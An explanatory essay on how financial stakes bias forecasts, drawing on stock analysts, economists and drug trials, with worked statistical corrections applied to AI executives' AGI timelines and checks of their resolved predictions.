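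*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) did find a divide. In interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, those at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading AI companies that AI could set off explosive growth. The contrast with LEAP may arise because views differ only at the few companies closest to AGI, a difference that a broad "industry" category hides. It may also be an accident of who was interviewed. Either way, researchers at those companies have the largest stakes, the best private information and perhaps the strongest prior belief in AGI, so the divide doesn't show which of these matters.

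The widest gap in LEAP is between the panel and people outside it. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expects much slower progress. The leaders also have the most money at stake, so incentive bias would produce this pattern. But they founded or joined their companies partly because they already believed in AGI, and they use their own definitions of it. Reporters also choose which leaders to quote. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* mentions that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff of Salesforce compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. Both men run large AI businesses, and including them would narrow the gap.

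Gizmodo also reported that the experts gave the leaders' timeline a 23% chance of coming true, but LEAP had asked panelists to predict what share of their fellow panelists would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. Someone who was certain that progress would be rapid could still have answered 60% if they expected the rest of the panel to be slow to admit it. Readers objected to the original wording, and the institute changed its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The gap between the leaders and the panel can't be calculated from the leaders' dates and the 23%, because the two measure different things.

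### Reweighting and regression

Reweighting is a standard way to correct for some groups being less likely to reply to a survey. In the 2023 survey, people from industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who didn't reply. If 30% of those who didn't reply worked in industry, industry would make up about 18% of respondents but 28% of everyone invited. To correct for this, an analyst would count each answer from industry about one and a half times and every other answer slightly less than once. Even if industry's average forecast date were ten years earlier than everyone else's, reweighting would move the overall average by only one year.

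Reweighting assumes that the people who answered resemble the people in their group who didn't. That is doubtful if those with the most shares or the most secrets are the least willing to reply. Reweighting also can't add the views of people the survey never reached. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the December 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. The analyst also has to decide what the average should represent, because industry needs more weight if the aim is to match the AI profession, as here, but less if the aim is to limit the influence of people with a stake. Either way, reweighting changes how much each group's bias affects the average without changing the bias itself.

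Regression tries to estimate the bias itself. The analyst fits an equation such as

*date = baseline + b × company + effects of education, field and experience + error*

where *company* is 1 for people who work at an AI company and 0 for everyone else. The number *b* is then the difference in years between company staff and other people with the same education, field and experience. Suppose the company staff's average date is ten years earlier than the academics', and that 60% of the staff but only 30% of the academics took their first degree in Asia. If an Asian degree goes with an 11-year-earlier date, as in the 2023 survey, education accounts for 30% of 11 years, or 3.3 years of the gap. The regression would put *b* at about −6.7.

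Those 6.7 years measure the effect of a financial stake only if the regression includes everything else that differs between the groups and affects their dates. For AGI this condition fails almost by definition, because the analyst can't see forecasters' private information. Adding more variables can also make the estimate worse. If the analyst adds a question about how impressive recent progress has been, and owning shares makes people more impressed, the analyst will mistake part of the bias for an honest difference of opinion.

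Following the same people over time would reduce the selection problem. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed people who had answered a similar survey in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They believed nobody had done this before for forecasts of AI progress. Analysts could use the same design to study researchers who join AI companies. Suppose a group of them forecast AGI for 2038 before they join and for 2033 two years later, while colleagues who stay at their universities move from 2040 to 2039. The joiners' initial optimism can't by itself explain why their forecasts moved four years further, because their first answers already reflected it. But people who are becoming more optimistic may be more likely to join.

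New employees receive shares and access to unreleased models at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one changes their AGI forecasts. Forecasts from people who have only one of the two could help separate the effects. Outside testers may see unreleased models without owning shares, and former employees may keep their shares after losing access. If the testers' forecast dates moved as far as the employees' did, private information would be the likelier cause. If only the employees' dates moved, the likelier cause would be their shares or loyalty to the company.

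## Corrections that work where outcomes are known: analysts, economists and drug trials

Stock analysts issue many recommendations, and within a year or two share prices show how good each one was. Economists' growth forecasts can be compared with official figures every year, and several research teams often test the same drug. In these fields, researchers can check whether people with a financial stake tend to be wrong in the direction that pays them, which nobody can yet do for AGI forecasts.

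### Regressing errors on stakes

The basic method relates the error in each forecast to the forecaster's stake:

*forecast − outcome = a + b × stake + c × other features + residual*

Suppose several hundred people have forecast when various new products would go on sale. *Stake* is 1 for employees of the company making the product and 0 for everyone else. The analyst measures errors in months and finds that *a* is −2 and *b* is −3. The *a* term is the average error of people without a stake, whose dates were two months too early. The *b* term is the extra error that goes with having a stake, so employees' dates were three months earlier still. The *c* term allows for other things that affect errors, such as how complicated the product is, and the residual is mostly noise. If an employee now forecasts June, removing *b* gives September, and removing *a* as well gives November. When the analyst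 knows how much money each forecaster has at stake, *b* becomes the extra error per dollar.

Private information is much less of a problem here than in a regression on AGI dates. Employees will know about hidden delays to some products and unexpected progress on others. This knowledge makes their forecasts more accurate, but over hundreds of products it should not make them consistently earlier or later. An honest insider should therefore have smaller errors than an outsider, with some forecasts too early and others too late.

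Selection is harder to remove. If optimists are more likely to join the company, *b* includes their optimism as well as the effect of the stake. This hardly matters to a reader who only wants a better date, because both make the employees' dates too early. But it matters a lot to a regulator deciding whether to ban employees from owning shares, because a ban wouldn't change the optimism they already had when they joined.

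The method needs forecasts of many different outcomes. However many people forecast a single event, the analyst subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, so *b* is just the gap between the groups' forecasts. Running the regression after AGI arrived would therefore give the same *b* as a survey taken years earlier. The arrival date would show which group had come closer, but a group can come closer once by luck. The forecasters' stakes also have to vary, because otherwise *b* can't be separated from *a*. Finally, past questions have to resemble the new one. A three-month bias in forecasts of phone launches is a poor guide to the bias in forecasts of nuclear fusion.

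### Analysts and their banks' clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank usually underwrites the offering, setting the price and finding the buyers. The same bank employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Michaely and Womack (1999) report in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that analysts who helped to win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of colleagues who didn't. An internal memo at Morgan Stanley set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

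But an underwriter's analyst also learns a great deal about the company while preparing the offering, so may give better advice. Michaely and Womack tested the two possibilities on 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations in the first year after the offerings, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. A "buy" is an implicit forecast that the share will beat the market, so they compared each share's return with the return on companies of similar size. If the underwriters' analysts knew more, their picks should have done better than the others.

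Over the following year, shares that the underwriters' analysts had recommended returned 5.3% less than similar-sized companies, while the other analysts' picks returned 13.1% more. Michaely and Womack then ran a regression much like the one above, with the later return in place of the forecast error. After allowing for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the recommendation, a "buy" from the underwriter was followed by a return 15.5 percentage points lower than a "buy" from another analyst. That figure is the equivalent of *b*, but its standard error is about 8 points, so the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 31 points.

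Underwriters also seem to have timed their recommendations to help clients whose shares were doing badly. In the 30 trading days before a recommendation, the shares that underwriters' analysts picked had fallen by 1.6% relative to similar companies, while other analysts' picks had risen by 4.1%.

Selection could still explain part of the result, because a company may choose the bank that honestly thinks most highly of it. Michaely and Womack found that 12 of 14 large banks made better recommendations on other banks' offerings than on their own. This rules out the explanation that underwriters employed worse analysts, but a bank may still win the deals it is most enthusiastic about. The researchers also asked 26 finance professionals which explanation they found more convincing, and 23 chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers had no obvious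 reason to make their own industry look bad, but they were giving opinions, with no more evidence than the researchers had.

Investors seem to have known that they should discount an underwriter's advice. Around the day of a recommendation, shares rose by 2.7% if it came from the underwriter and 4.4% if it came from someone else. But the discount seems to have been too small, because the shares recommended by underwriters performed worse afterwards. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, found more reassuring results. They measured each analyst's conflict by how the employer earned its revenue, which also captured the hope of winning new clients. Analysts with larger conflicts made more favourable recommendations, but investors appeared to discount them properly, and the shares' later performance didn't depend on the size of the conflict. So there is stronger evidence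 that analysts with a stake are too optimistic than that they mislead investors.

Michaely and Womack also sorted the companies by who had recommended them. Two years after the offering, the 63 companies with a "buy" only from their own underwriter had returned 18.1% less than similar companies. The 44 with a "buy" only from other analysts had returned 45% more, and the 41 with both had returned 33.6% more. Some of the gains came before the recommendations, since independent analysts favoured shares that had already risen. Still, a "buy" from the underwriter seems to have added nothing to one from an independent analyst, in which case an investor could have ignored it.

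Ignoring AI company staff in the same way would be riskier. A company going public has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts, so outside analysts can see most of what matters, but an AI company can keep its most important results private. The study also covered hundreds of companies, and each bank had a stake in some of them but not others. AI company staff are forecasting a single event in which they have a stake, so their forecasts can't be compared with ones they made without a stake.

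### Strategy or sincere optimism

An incentive bias can come from sincere belief or deliberate distortion. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found a way to distinguish the two using two kinds of statement that analysts make about the same company. Analysts recommend whether to buy its stock, and small investors are especially likely to follow that advice. Analysts also forecast its earnings, which professional investors watch more closely.

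An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both her recommendation and her earnings forecast. One who is trying to get small investors to buy can issue a glowing recommendation while keeping the earnings forecast low. Suppose most analysts rate a share "hold" and expect earnings of $2.00 a share. An analyst who says "buy" and forecasts $2.20 may just like the company, but if she forecasts $1.90, sincere optimism is a poor explanation. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that the second pattern was common, and more so where analysts' interests conflicted more with those of investors.

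When an analyst gives a company's stock a high recommendation but forecasts low earnings, the forecast may be strategic too, because managers like to beat expectations and a low forecast makes this easier. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who did this became less accurate about those companies but were more likely to stay at the same firm or avoid demotion. The contradiction shows that the analyst is being strategic, but the analyst may not believe either statement.

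The test works because analysts issue both statements about the same company, often on the same day, and each can be compared with statements from hundreds of other analysts. AI executives rarely give even one probability for AGI. When they say different things to different audiences, they are often also using different definitions of AGI or speaking at different times.

### What happened when the stake changed

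In 2003, American regulators settled with large investment banks that they had accused of publishing biased research to please clients. The Global Settlement, which eventually covered 12 banks, imposed fines and separated the analysts from the bankers. Similar but looser rules took effect across the industry at about the same time. This gave researchers something close to an experiment, because the analysts' incentives changed while their task stayed the same.

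*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) summarises a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller of analysts' share recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They compared each analyst's rating of a share with the median rating from all analysts who covered it, and measured how much more favourable the rating was when the analyst's bank sold the company's shares or debt or advised it on mergers. This bias fell by as much as 81% after the settlement at the 12 banks in the settlement. It remained strong at large banks outside the settlement, even though the industry-wide rules applied to them too.

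The comparison with banks outside the settlement makes the result much more convincing. The internet bubble had burst shortly before the settlement, which might have made analysts everywhere more cautious. If that had caused the improvement, the other banks should have improved too. The bias that remained at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Analysts who joined later showed none, and by the end of the period the remaining bias had disappeared. At the other banks, both new and old analysts were biased. The settlement may therefore have worked partly by changing whom the 12 banks hired or how they trained them. A correction based on those banks' earlier record would soon have been too large.

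Other studies found a less complete change. Wang and Kadan reported in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that, after the reforms, analysts whose bank had a role in a share offering were no longer more likely to issue an optimistic recommendation, but were still especially reluctant to issue a pessimistic one. In the published version, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) added that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative. Investors learn more from a "buy" when analysts don't give one to almost every company. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the research and found that it generally linked the reforms with better recommendations.

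The reforms also deprived the public of advice from some of the best-informed people. Banks could no longer use investment-banking revenue to pay for research, and Guan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regulations and Brain Drain*, found that star analysts at these banks became more likely to leave the profession or go to work for investors. A similar loss could follow if AI companies banned their staff from owning shares or from talking about AGI.

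The 12 banks' special restrictions have now ended. The SEC, the American securities regulator, agreed in December 2025 to end the remaining ones (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*), and a court has approved this. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. He argues that a FINRA rule now manages the same conflicts at more than 250 other firms as well. He points out that when analysts broke the rules while competing for a 2014 share offering, several of them worked at banks under the settlement. Cook is defending his own organisation's rule, and the study that Larocque summarises found the earlier industry-wide rules largely ineffective. But the study's data end in 2009, six years before FINRA adopted the current rule, so it doesn't show whether that rule works.

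In AI, financial stakes have changed suddenly once, in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments. An analyst could compare the dates OpenAI executives predicted for AGI before and after the change with those predicted by executives elsewhere. But any effect of the new contract terms would be very hard to detect, because only a few executives give dates, and both the value of their shares and the models changed enormously in the same year.

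### Economists who need to be noticed

A financial interest can also spread forecasts out without moving their average. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) argued that an economist's employer may value publicity as well as accuracy. If everyone expects growth of 3%, an economist who says 3% will get little attention for being right. One who says 5% will usually be wrong, but will become famous if growth reaches 5%.

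They tested this with twenty years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of professional forecasters. Their theory predicted that forecasters who depended most on publicity would stray furthest from the consensus. Independent consultants, who had to attract clients under their own names, strayed further than economists at banks and industrial companies, who had less to gain from a spectacular success. The forecasters could hardly have thought that straying made them more accurate on average, since the consensus beat almost all of them over time.

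The regression of errors on stakes could miss this bias completely. If one consultant forecasts 1% and another 5%, their average is still 3%, and *b* would be zero. The analyst has to measure how far each forecast is from the consensus, regardless of direction. The remedy is different too, because averaging the consultants' forecasts removes much of this bias.

Some AGI forecasters probably have the same incentive. A newsletter writer or a small research group may get more attention for predicting 2028 or 2070 than for repeating the median. But Laster and colleagues could compare dozens of forecasts of the same official statistic each year. AGI forecasters use different definitions, so someone who seems to disagree with the consensus may only be answering a different question. There is also no yearly result to show whether the consensus is accurate.

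### Holding the drug fixed

A drug company that pays for a trial of its own product has a stake in the result. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. If 50 of every 100 non-industry studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

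Lapses in the obvious safeguards did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials were about as careful as others in assigning patients to treatments at random, and they were often better at concealing who got which treatment. A well-run trial can still favour the sponsor if, for example, it compares the new drug with too low a dose of an old one. But companies may also choose to fund drugs that already look promising, in which case their trials would turn out better even without any distortion.

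Oostrom (2024) dealt with this problem in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Suppose the maker of drug A sponsors one trial of A against B, and the maker of B sponsors another. If A wins the first and B wins the second, the quality of the drugs can't be the reason, because the drugs are the same in both trials. Oostrom found that a drug looked considerably more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Differences in trial design and patient selection explained little of this. Much of it seemed to come from unfavourable trials going unpublished, and the effect shrank as rules took hold that made companies register trials before running them.

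Nobody learns a drug's exact true effect, so these studies can't measure errors as Michaely and Womack could. Instead, they compare trials that asked the same question but had different sponsors. AGI forecasts don't allow this comparison. Two people with different stakes can both forecast when AGI will arrive, but the one at an AI company has usually seen different evidence, so a gap between their forecasts can't be attributed to their stakes alone.

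### Adjusting each study before combining them

Doctors can't wait for a perfect trial, so they often have to combine several flawed ones. The usual method gives more weight to trials with smaller random errors, which are mostly the larger ones. Since companies can afford large trials, a biased company trial may dominate the average.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) proposed a remedy in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. Assessors read each study and compare it with an ideal version that would have answered the question perfectly. For each flaw, they judge how far it probably moved the result and give a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. Adding up the flaws gives an expected bias and a measure of uncertainty for the whole study. The analyst then makes two changes:

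*adjusted result = reported result − expected bias*

*adjusted variance = variance from random error + variance of the bias*

The method weights each study by one divided by its adjusted variance. Turner and colleagues applied it to studies of anti-D, an injection for pregnant women whose blood type may cause them to make antibodies against their baby's blood.

A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Two trials test a drug for high blood pressure. The manufacturer's trial finds that the drug lowers pressure by 10 points, with a standard error of 1. A smaller independent trial finds a drop of 6 points, with a standard error of 2. The assessors think the manufacturer's trial probably overstates the effect by 3 points, give or take 2. They expect no particular bias in the independent trial but allow for a bias of 1 point either way.

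| | Manufacturer's trial | Independent trial | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported effect | 10 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Variance from random error | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Expected bias | 3 | 0 | – |
| Variance of the bias | 4 | 1 | – |
| Adjusted effect | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Adjusted variance | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Without the adjustment, the manufacturer's trial gets 80% of the weight, and the combined effect is 9.2 points. With it, the two trials get equal weight, the combined effect falls to 6.5 points, and its standard error rises from about 0.9 to 1.6. Enrolling ten times as many patients would add little weight to the manufacturer's trial, because it would reduce only the random error, lowering the trial's adjusted variance from 5 to 4.1.

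This method is attractive for AGI because, unlike the regression, it doesn't need outcomes for the question at hand. But it needs assessors who can estimate how large the biases are. In medicine, they can draw on hundreds of comparisons between well-run and badly run trials, or between trials with different sponsors. Someone assessing an AI executive's forecast has no comparable record, and a range of three to eight years would be mostly a guess. The simple version of the calculation also treats the biases as independent. If ten executives own similar shares, an analyst who adjusts each forecast separately will be far too confident in the average.

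### Separating bias, information and noise

A forecaster can be inaccurate because of bias, poor information or noise, and each needs a different remedy. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed the BIN model to measure all three. They used forecasts from a four-year series of tournaments that the US intelligence agencies sponsored, in which people gave probabilities for political and economic events.

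The model assumes that every event depends on a hidden score, which sums up everything that could have helped to predict it. The event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster forms an imperfect impression of the score and turns that impression into a probability. A forecaster's impression may be too high on average, which is bias. The part of the impression that rises and falls with the true score is information, and the part that varies for unrelated reasons is noise.

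Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 100 events, of which 30 happen. If her average probability is 40%, she has overestimated by ten percentage points, which suggests bias. But the average doesn't show how much she knows. If she gave about 80% to the events that happened and 23% to the others, she could distinguish them very well. If she gave 45% and 38%, she could hardly tell them apart, even though her average and bias are the same. If her probabilities also vary in ways unrelated to the outcomes, that variation counts as noise in the model.

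Satopää and colleagues used the model to find out why some forecasters did better than others. In the tournaments, training in probability, working in teams and selecting the most talented people had all improved accuracy. Less noise was an important part of the improvement in all three cases, even though one might expect training to reduce bias and teamwork to spread information. Noise can make a forecast bad too, so not every bad forecast should be blamed on the forecaster's motives.

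The model would be especially useful for AGI because it could separate what AI company staff know from what they would like to be true. If their forecasts had both more bias and more information than academics' forecasts, an analyst could remove the bias and keep the information. But fitting the model requires a record of how the same forecasters did on many events, some of which happened and some of which didn't, and "AGI by 2030" will have only one outcome.

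## A statistical correction for AGI dates, worked through

There is no record of resolved AGI forecasts, so an analyst who wants to correct a stated date has to assume a size for the bias and estimate how wrong that assumption might be. Turner and colleagues did this for medical studies. Their arithmetic also works for AGI dates if the analyst adds an estimate of the arrival date that doesn't depend on the forecaster.

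### One speaker

Statisticians call that estimate a prior. Suppose the analyst's prior is that AGI is 20 years away, with a standard deviation of 10, so the analyst gives roughly a two-in-three chance that it is between 10 and 30 years away. Counting from late 2026, 20 years is close to the 2047 median that Grace and colleagues found in 2023. The prior has to leave out what AI executives say. Metaculus users read executives' interviews, so an analyst who started from their median and then added an executive's date would partly count that executive's view twice.

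An executive now says that AGI is 3 years away. Without a stake, his dates would typically miss by 6 years, in either direction. That is his ordinary error, and it is smaller than the analyst's 10 because he has seen more of the evidence. If the prior, the ordinary error and the bias all follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the correction is

*corrected date = prior + weight × (stated date − expected bias − prior)*

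*weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + ordinary-error variance + bias variance)*

Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the prior variance is 100 and the ordinary-error variance is 36. If the analyst assumes no bias, the executive's date gets a weight of 100/136, or 74%. The corrected date, which statisticians call the posterior mean, is 20 + 0.74 × (3 − 20), or about 7.5 years. The remaining variance is the prior variance times one minus the weight, which gives a standard deviation of 5.1 years.

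Now suppose the analyst assumes that the executive's stake makes his date 5 years too early, give or take 5. The bias is −5, because it moves the date earlier, and its variance is 25. The formula treats the executive's forecast of "3 years" as "8 years" and lowers its weight to 62%, so the corrected date is 12.5 years away.

| Assumed bias (years) | Weight on what speakers say | Corrected date (years away) | Standard deviation |
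|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| −5, give or take 5 | 62% | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| −5, give or take 15 | 28% | 16.7 | 8.5 |
| −5, give or take 5, with unlimited speakers | 80% | 10.4 | 4.5 |

Subtracting the bias explains only part of the change. If the analyst knew that the bias was exactly 5 years, the corrected estimate would be 11.2 years. It rises to 12.5 because the analyst is unsure of the bias and so gives the executive's date less weight. With a margin of 15 years, the esti­mate moves most of the way back to the prior. An analyst can also give the date little weight without accusing the executive of exaggerating. If the analyst thinks the bias is as likely to be late as early, with an expected value of zero, give or take 15 years, the estimate is 15.3 years, compared with 7.5 if the analyst knew there was no bias.

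For a reader who only wants a better date, the bias can also include the optimism that led the executive to join an AI company.

The normal distribution is convenient but not quite right for dates, because in the first row of the table it leaves about a 7% chance that AGI has already arrived. An analyst can avoid this by working with the logarithm of the number of years until AGI. The bias then becomes a factor instead of a number of years. For example, an executive might typically put AGI half as far away as he should.

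### More speakers with the same bias

Ten executives who all say AGI is 3 years away provide little more evidence than one if they own similar shares and hear the same arguments, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. Even if their ordinary errors are independent, the corrected forecast is 10.7 years with a standard deviation of 4.7 years, which is not much smaller than with one executive.

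An analyst who wrongly treated the ten biases as independent would get 8.7 years with a standard deviation of 2.4 years, and would be about twice as confident as is justified. When the shared bias is accounted for, adding speakers can't reduce the standard deviation below about 4.5 years, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about that bias.

The result then depends largely on the assumed bias. With unlimited speakers who all say 3 years, an expected bias of zero gives 6.4 years, −5 gives 10.4 and −10 gives 14.4, all with the same margin of 5. Every extra year of assumed bias adds 0.8 years to the result. Two analysts who disagree only about the bias could therefore get results eight years apart, and interviewing more executives would not narrow the gap.

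### Several companies

Executives at different companies probably share some of their bias but not all of it. One company may be about to sell shares while another is already rich. A hierarchical model, which estimates biases at several levels at once, allows for this:

*stated date = true date + industry bias + company bias + ordinary error*

Suppose the industry bias is −5 years, give or take 4, and each company differs from the industry by about 3 years either way. The variances, 16 and 9, add up to 25, as before, so unlimited speakers from one company would still give 10.4 years with a standard deviation of 4.5. If the speakers came from five companies and all said 3 years, the company biases would partly cancel, giving 9.8 years with a standard deviation of 3.9. Adding more companies could not lower the standard deviation below 3.7.

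The model can estimate how companies' biases differ from each other. If one company's staff say 3 years and another's say 9, some of that difference is probably company bias. But if every company's dates were another four years too early, the statements would look exactly as they would if AGI were four years closer. The estimate of industry-wide bias therefore has to come from something other than these statements.

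If the analyst has claims whose outcomes are known, a hierarchical model can also help them avoid overreacting to a short record. Suppose companies' claims are on average 4 months too early, individual companies' biases typically differ from that average by 3 months, and a single claim has a random error of 6 months. One company has four resolved claims that were on average 10 months early. The random error in that average is 3 months, as large as the typical difference between companies, so the model gives equal weight to the company's average and the overall average, and estimates the company's bias at 7 months. With 36 claims that were also on average 10 months early, the company's average would get nine-tenths of the weight, and the estimate would be 9.4 months.

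### Claims that have come due

AI executives often predict what AI will do within a year or two, and some of those deadlines have passed, so these resolved claims are the obvious place to look for the size of the bias. The wording of Amodei's two March 2025 claims below comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). His Davos claim comes from HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026), and the other claims come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts by many people.

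| Speaker | Made in | Claim | Due | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false, in Taylor's judgement |
| Amodei | March 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed; Anthropic alone got there about a year late |
| Amodei | March 2025 | Within a year, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" code | March 2026 | Not reached, but he said only "may" |
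| Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic | 2025 | Models "able to autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026" | Mid-2026 | Met, on one standard test |
| Musk, on superintelligence | 2025 | "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met so far |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI could do "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work in 6 to 12 months | January 2027 | Open |
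| Anthropic | 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Altman | 2025 | "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |

Amodei's claim about 90% of code has the best-documented outcome, but people still disagree about it because he didn't say whose code he meant. It was wrong as a claim about all software. According to HNGN, AI writes 25% to 40% of the code at other software companies. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, collected higher figures from some firms, including 75% at Google, but warned that companies count different things. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave the prediction an F when The Information asked it for a grade after six months.

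Amodei's prediction was late if we read it more charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated seven months after he spoke that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared projects, though the share was around 90% on a minority of teams. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company-wide figure for May 2026 as more than 80%. The company's prospectus gives more than 90% for September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). So Anthropic probably passed 90% some 14 to 18 months after the claim, rather than the three to six he predicted. This range is approximate, because the prospectus doesn't define what counts as a contribution to the code, and Anthropic concedes in it that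 no third party has verified several of its operating figures.

People with a financial stake judged the claim more generously. In the autumn of 2025 Amodei said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when his interviewer pressed him. The Indian Express' *‘Claude writing Claude’* reports that Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said in February 2026 that Amodei had predicted 90% and "today it's effectively 100%". Three months later, the company put the figure at more than 80%. An analyst who relied on speakers' own assessments of their predictions would conclude that they had hardly any bias.

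Schrittwieser's claim came true by the most widely used measure. Anthropic reports that by early 2026 one of its models could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can handle, then found that a newer model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. However, METR's usual standard only requires a model to succeed in half of its attempts, a lower rate than most employers would expect for a day's work.

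Two other well-known claims are harder to use. In January 2025, Altman suggested that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. Coding agents spread quickly in 2025 but personal assistant agents did not, so whether he was right depends on what counts as joining the workforce. In almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk predicted that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. This is closer to one error repeated ten times than to ten separate errors, and counting it as ten would let one person and one technology dominate the estimate of everyone else's bias.

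The unresolved claims are more ambitious, and some may still prove correct. Anthropic said in an amended prospectus in November that it could "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). People were still directing the development of its models then.

### People with less at stake

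A record of forecasting dates that were too early shows financial bias only if people without a financial stake forecast more accurately. Many of those people have instead underestimated AI progress. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the first two of Grace's surveys of AI researchers with what happened. Some of these researchers work in industry, but few are likely to have as much money at stake as a founder.

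The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well, since of the milestones that Alexander could grade as early or late, six arrived later than the median forecast and six earlier. Those who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates, eight of them outside the range that the researchers were 90% sure of. The researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in 2025, but Alexander judged that it had done so in 2021. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, in the judges' view, reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

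Alexander graded the 2022 survey before 2024, the earliest median date on its list, so he could only have found milestones that arrived early. The absence of late ones therefore proves little. This problem affects the five-milestone error less, because the timing of the grading can't explain a ten-year forecast for something that was three months away.

These errors affect the correction because the prior came from researchers like these. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. If researchers tend to notice progress late, the 20-year prior may be too long. With a 15-year prior and everything else unchanged, the executive's corrected forecast falls from 12.5 years to 10.7. An analyst who corrects for the executives' optimism but not the researchers' pessimism will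 get a date that is too late.

People without large stakes don't always err in that direction. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They expected the best score to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But they underestimated how much the leading AI companies would earn, expecting about half the actual amount.

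The analyst needs the difference between the errors that people with and without a stake make *on the same questions*. Executives choose their own questions, and Grace and colleagues chose different ones. Everyone on the LEAP panel gets the same checkable questions, so its results could eventually supply this difference.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors work outside those companies. They checked their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

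| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecasters got 65% by averaging within each category first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also scored badly, because they had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario, as one of them explained to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts. The low score is therefore weaker evidence about the pace of change since then.

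The length of coding tasks that AI can complete increased at 66% of the pace on the originally published graph. But that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

A scenario's dates can also differ from its authors' forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said that its dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, their rough median for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding was 2028, about a year later than in the story. Some of the gap between the scenario and events therefore comes from the scenario using earlier dates than its authors expected at publication.

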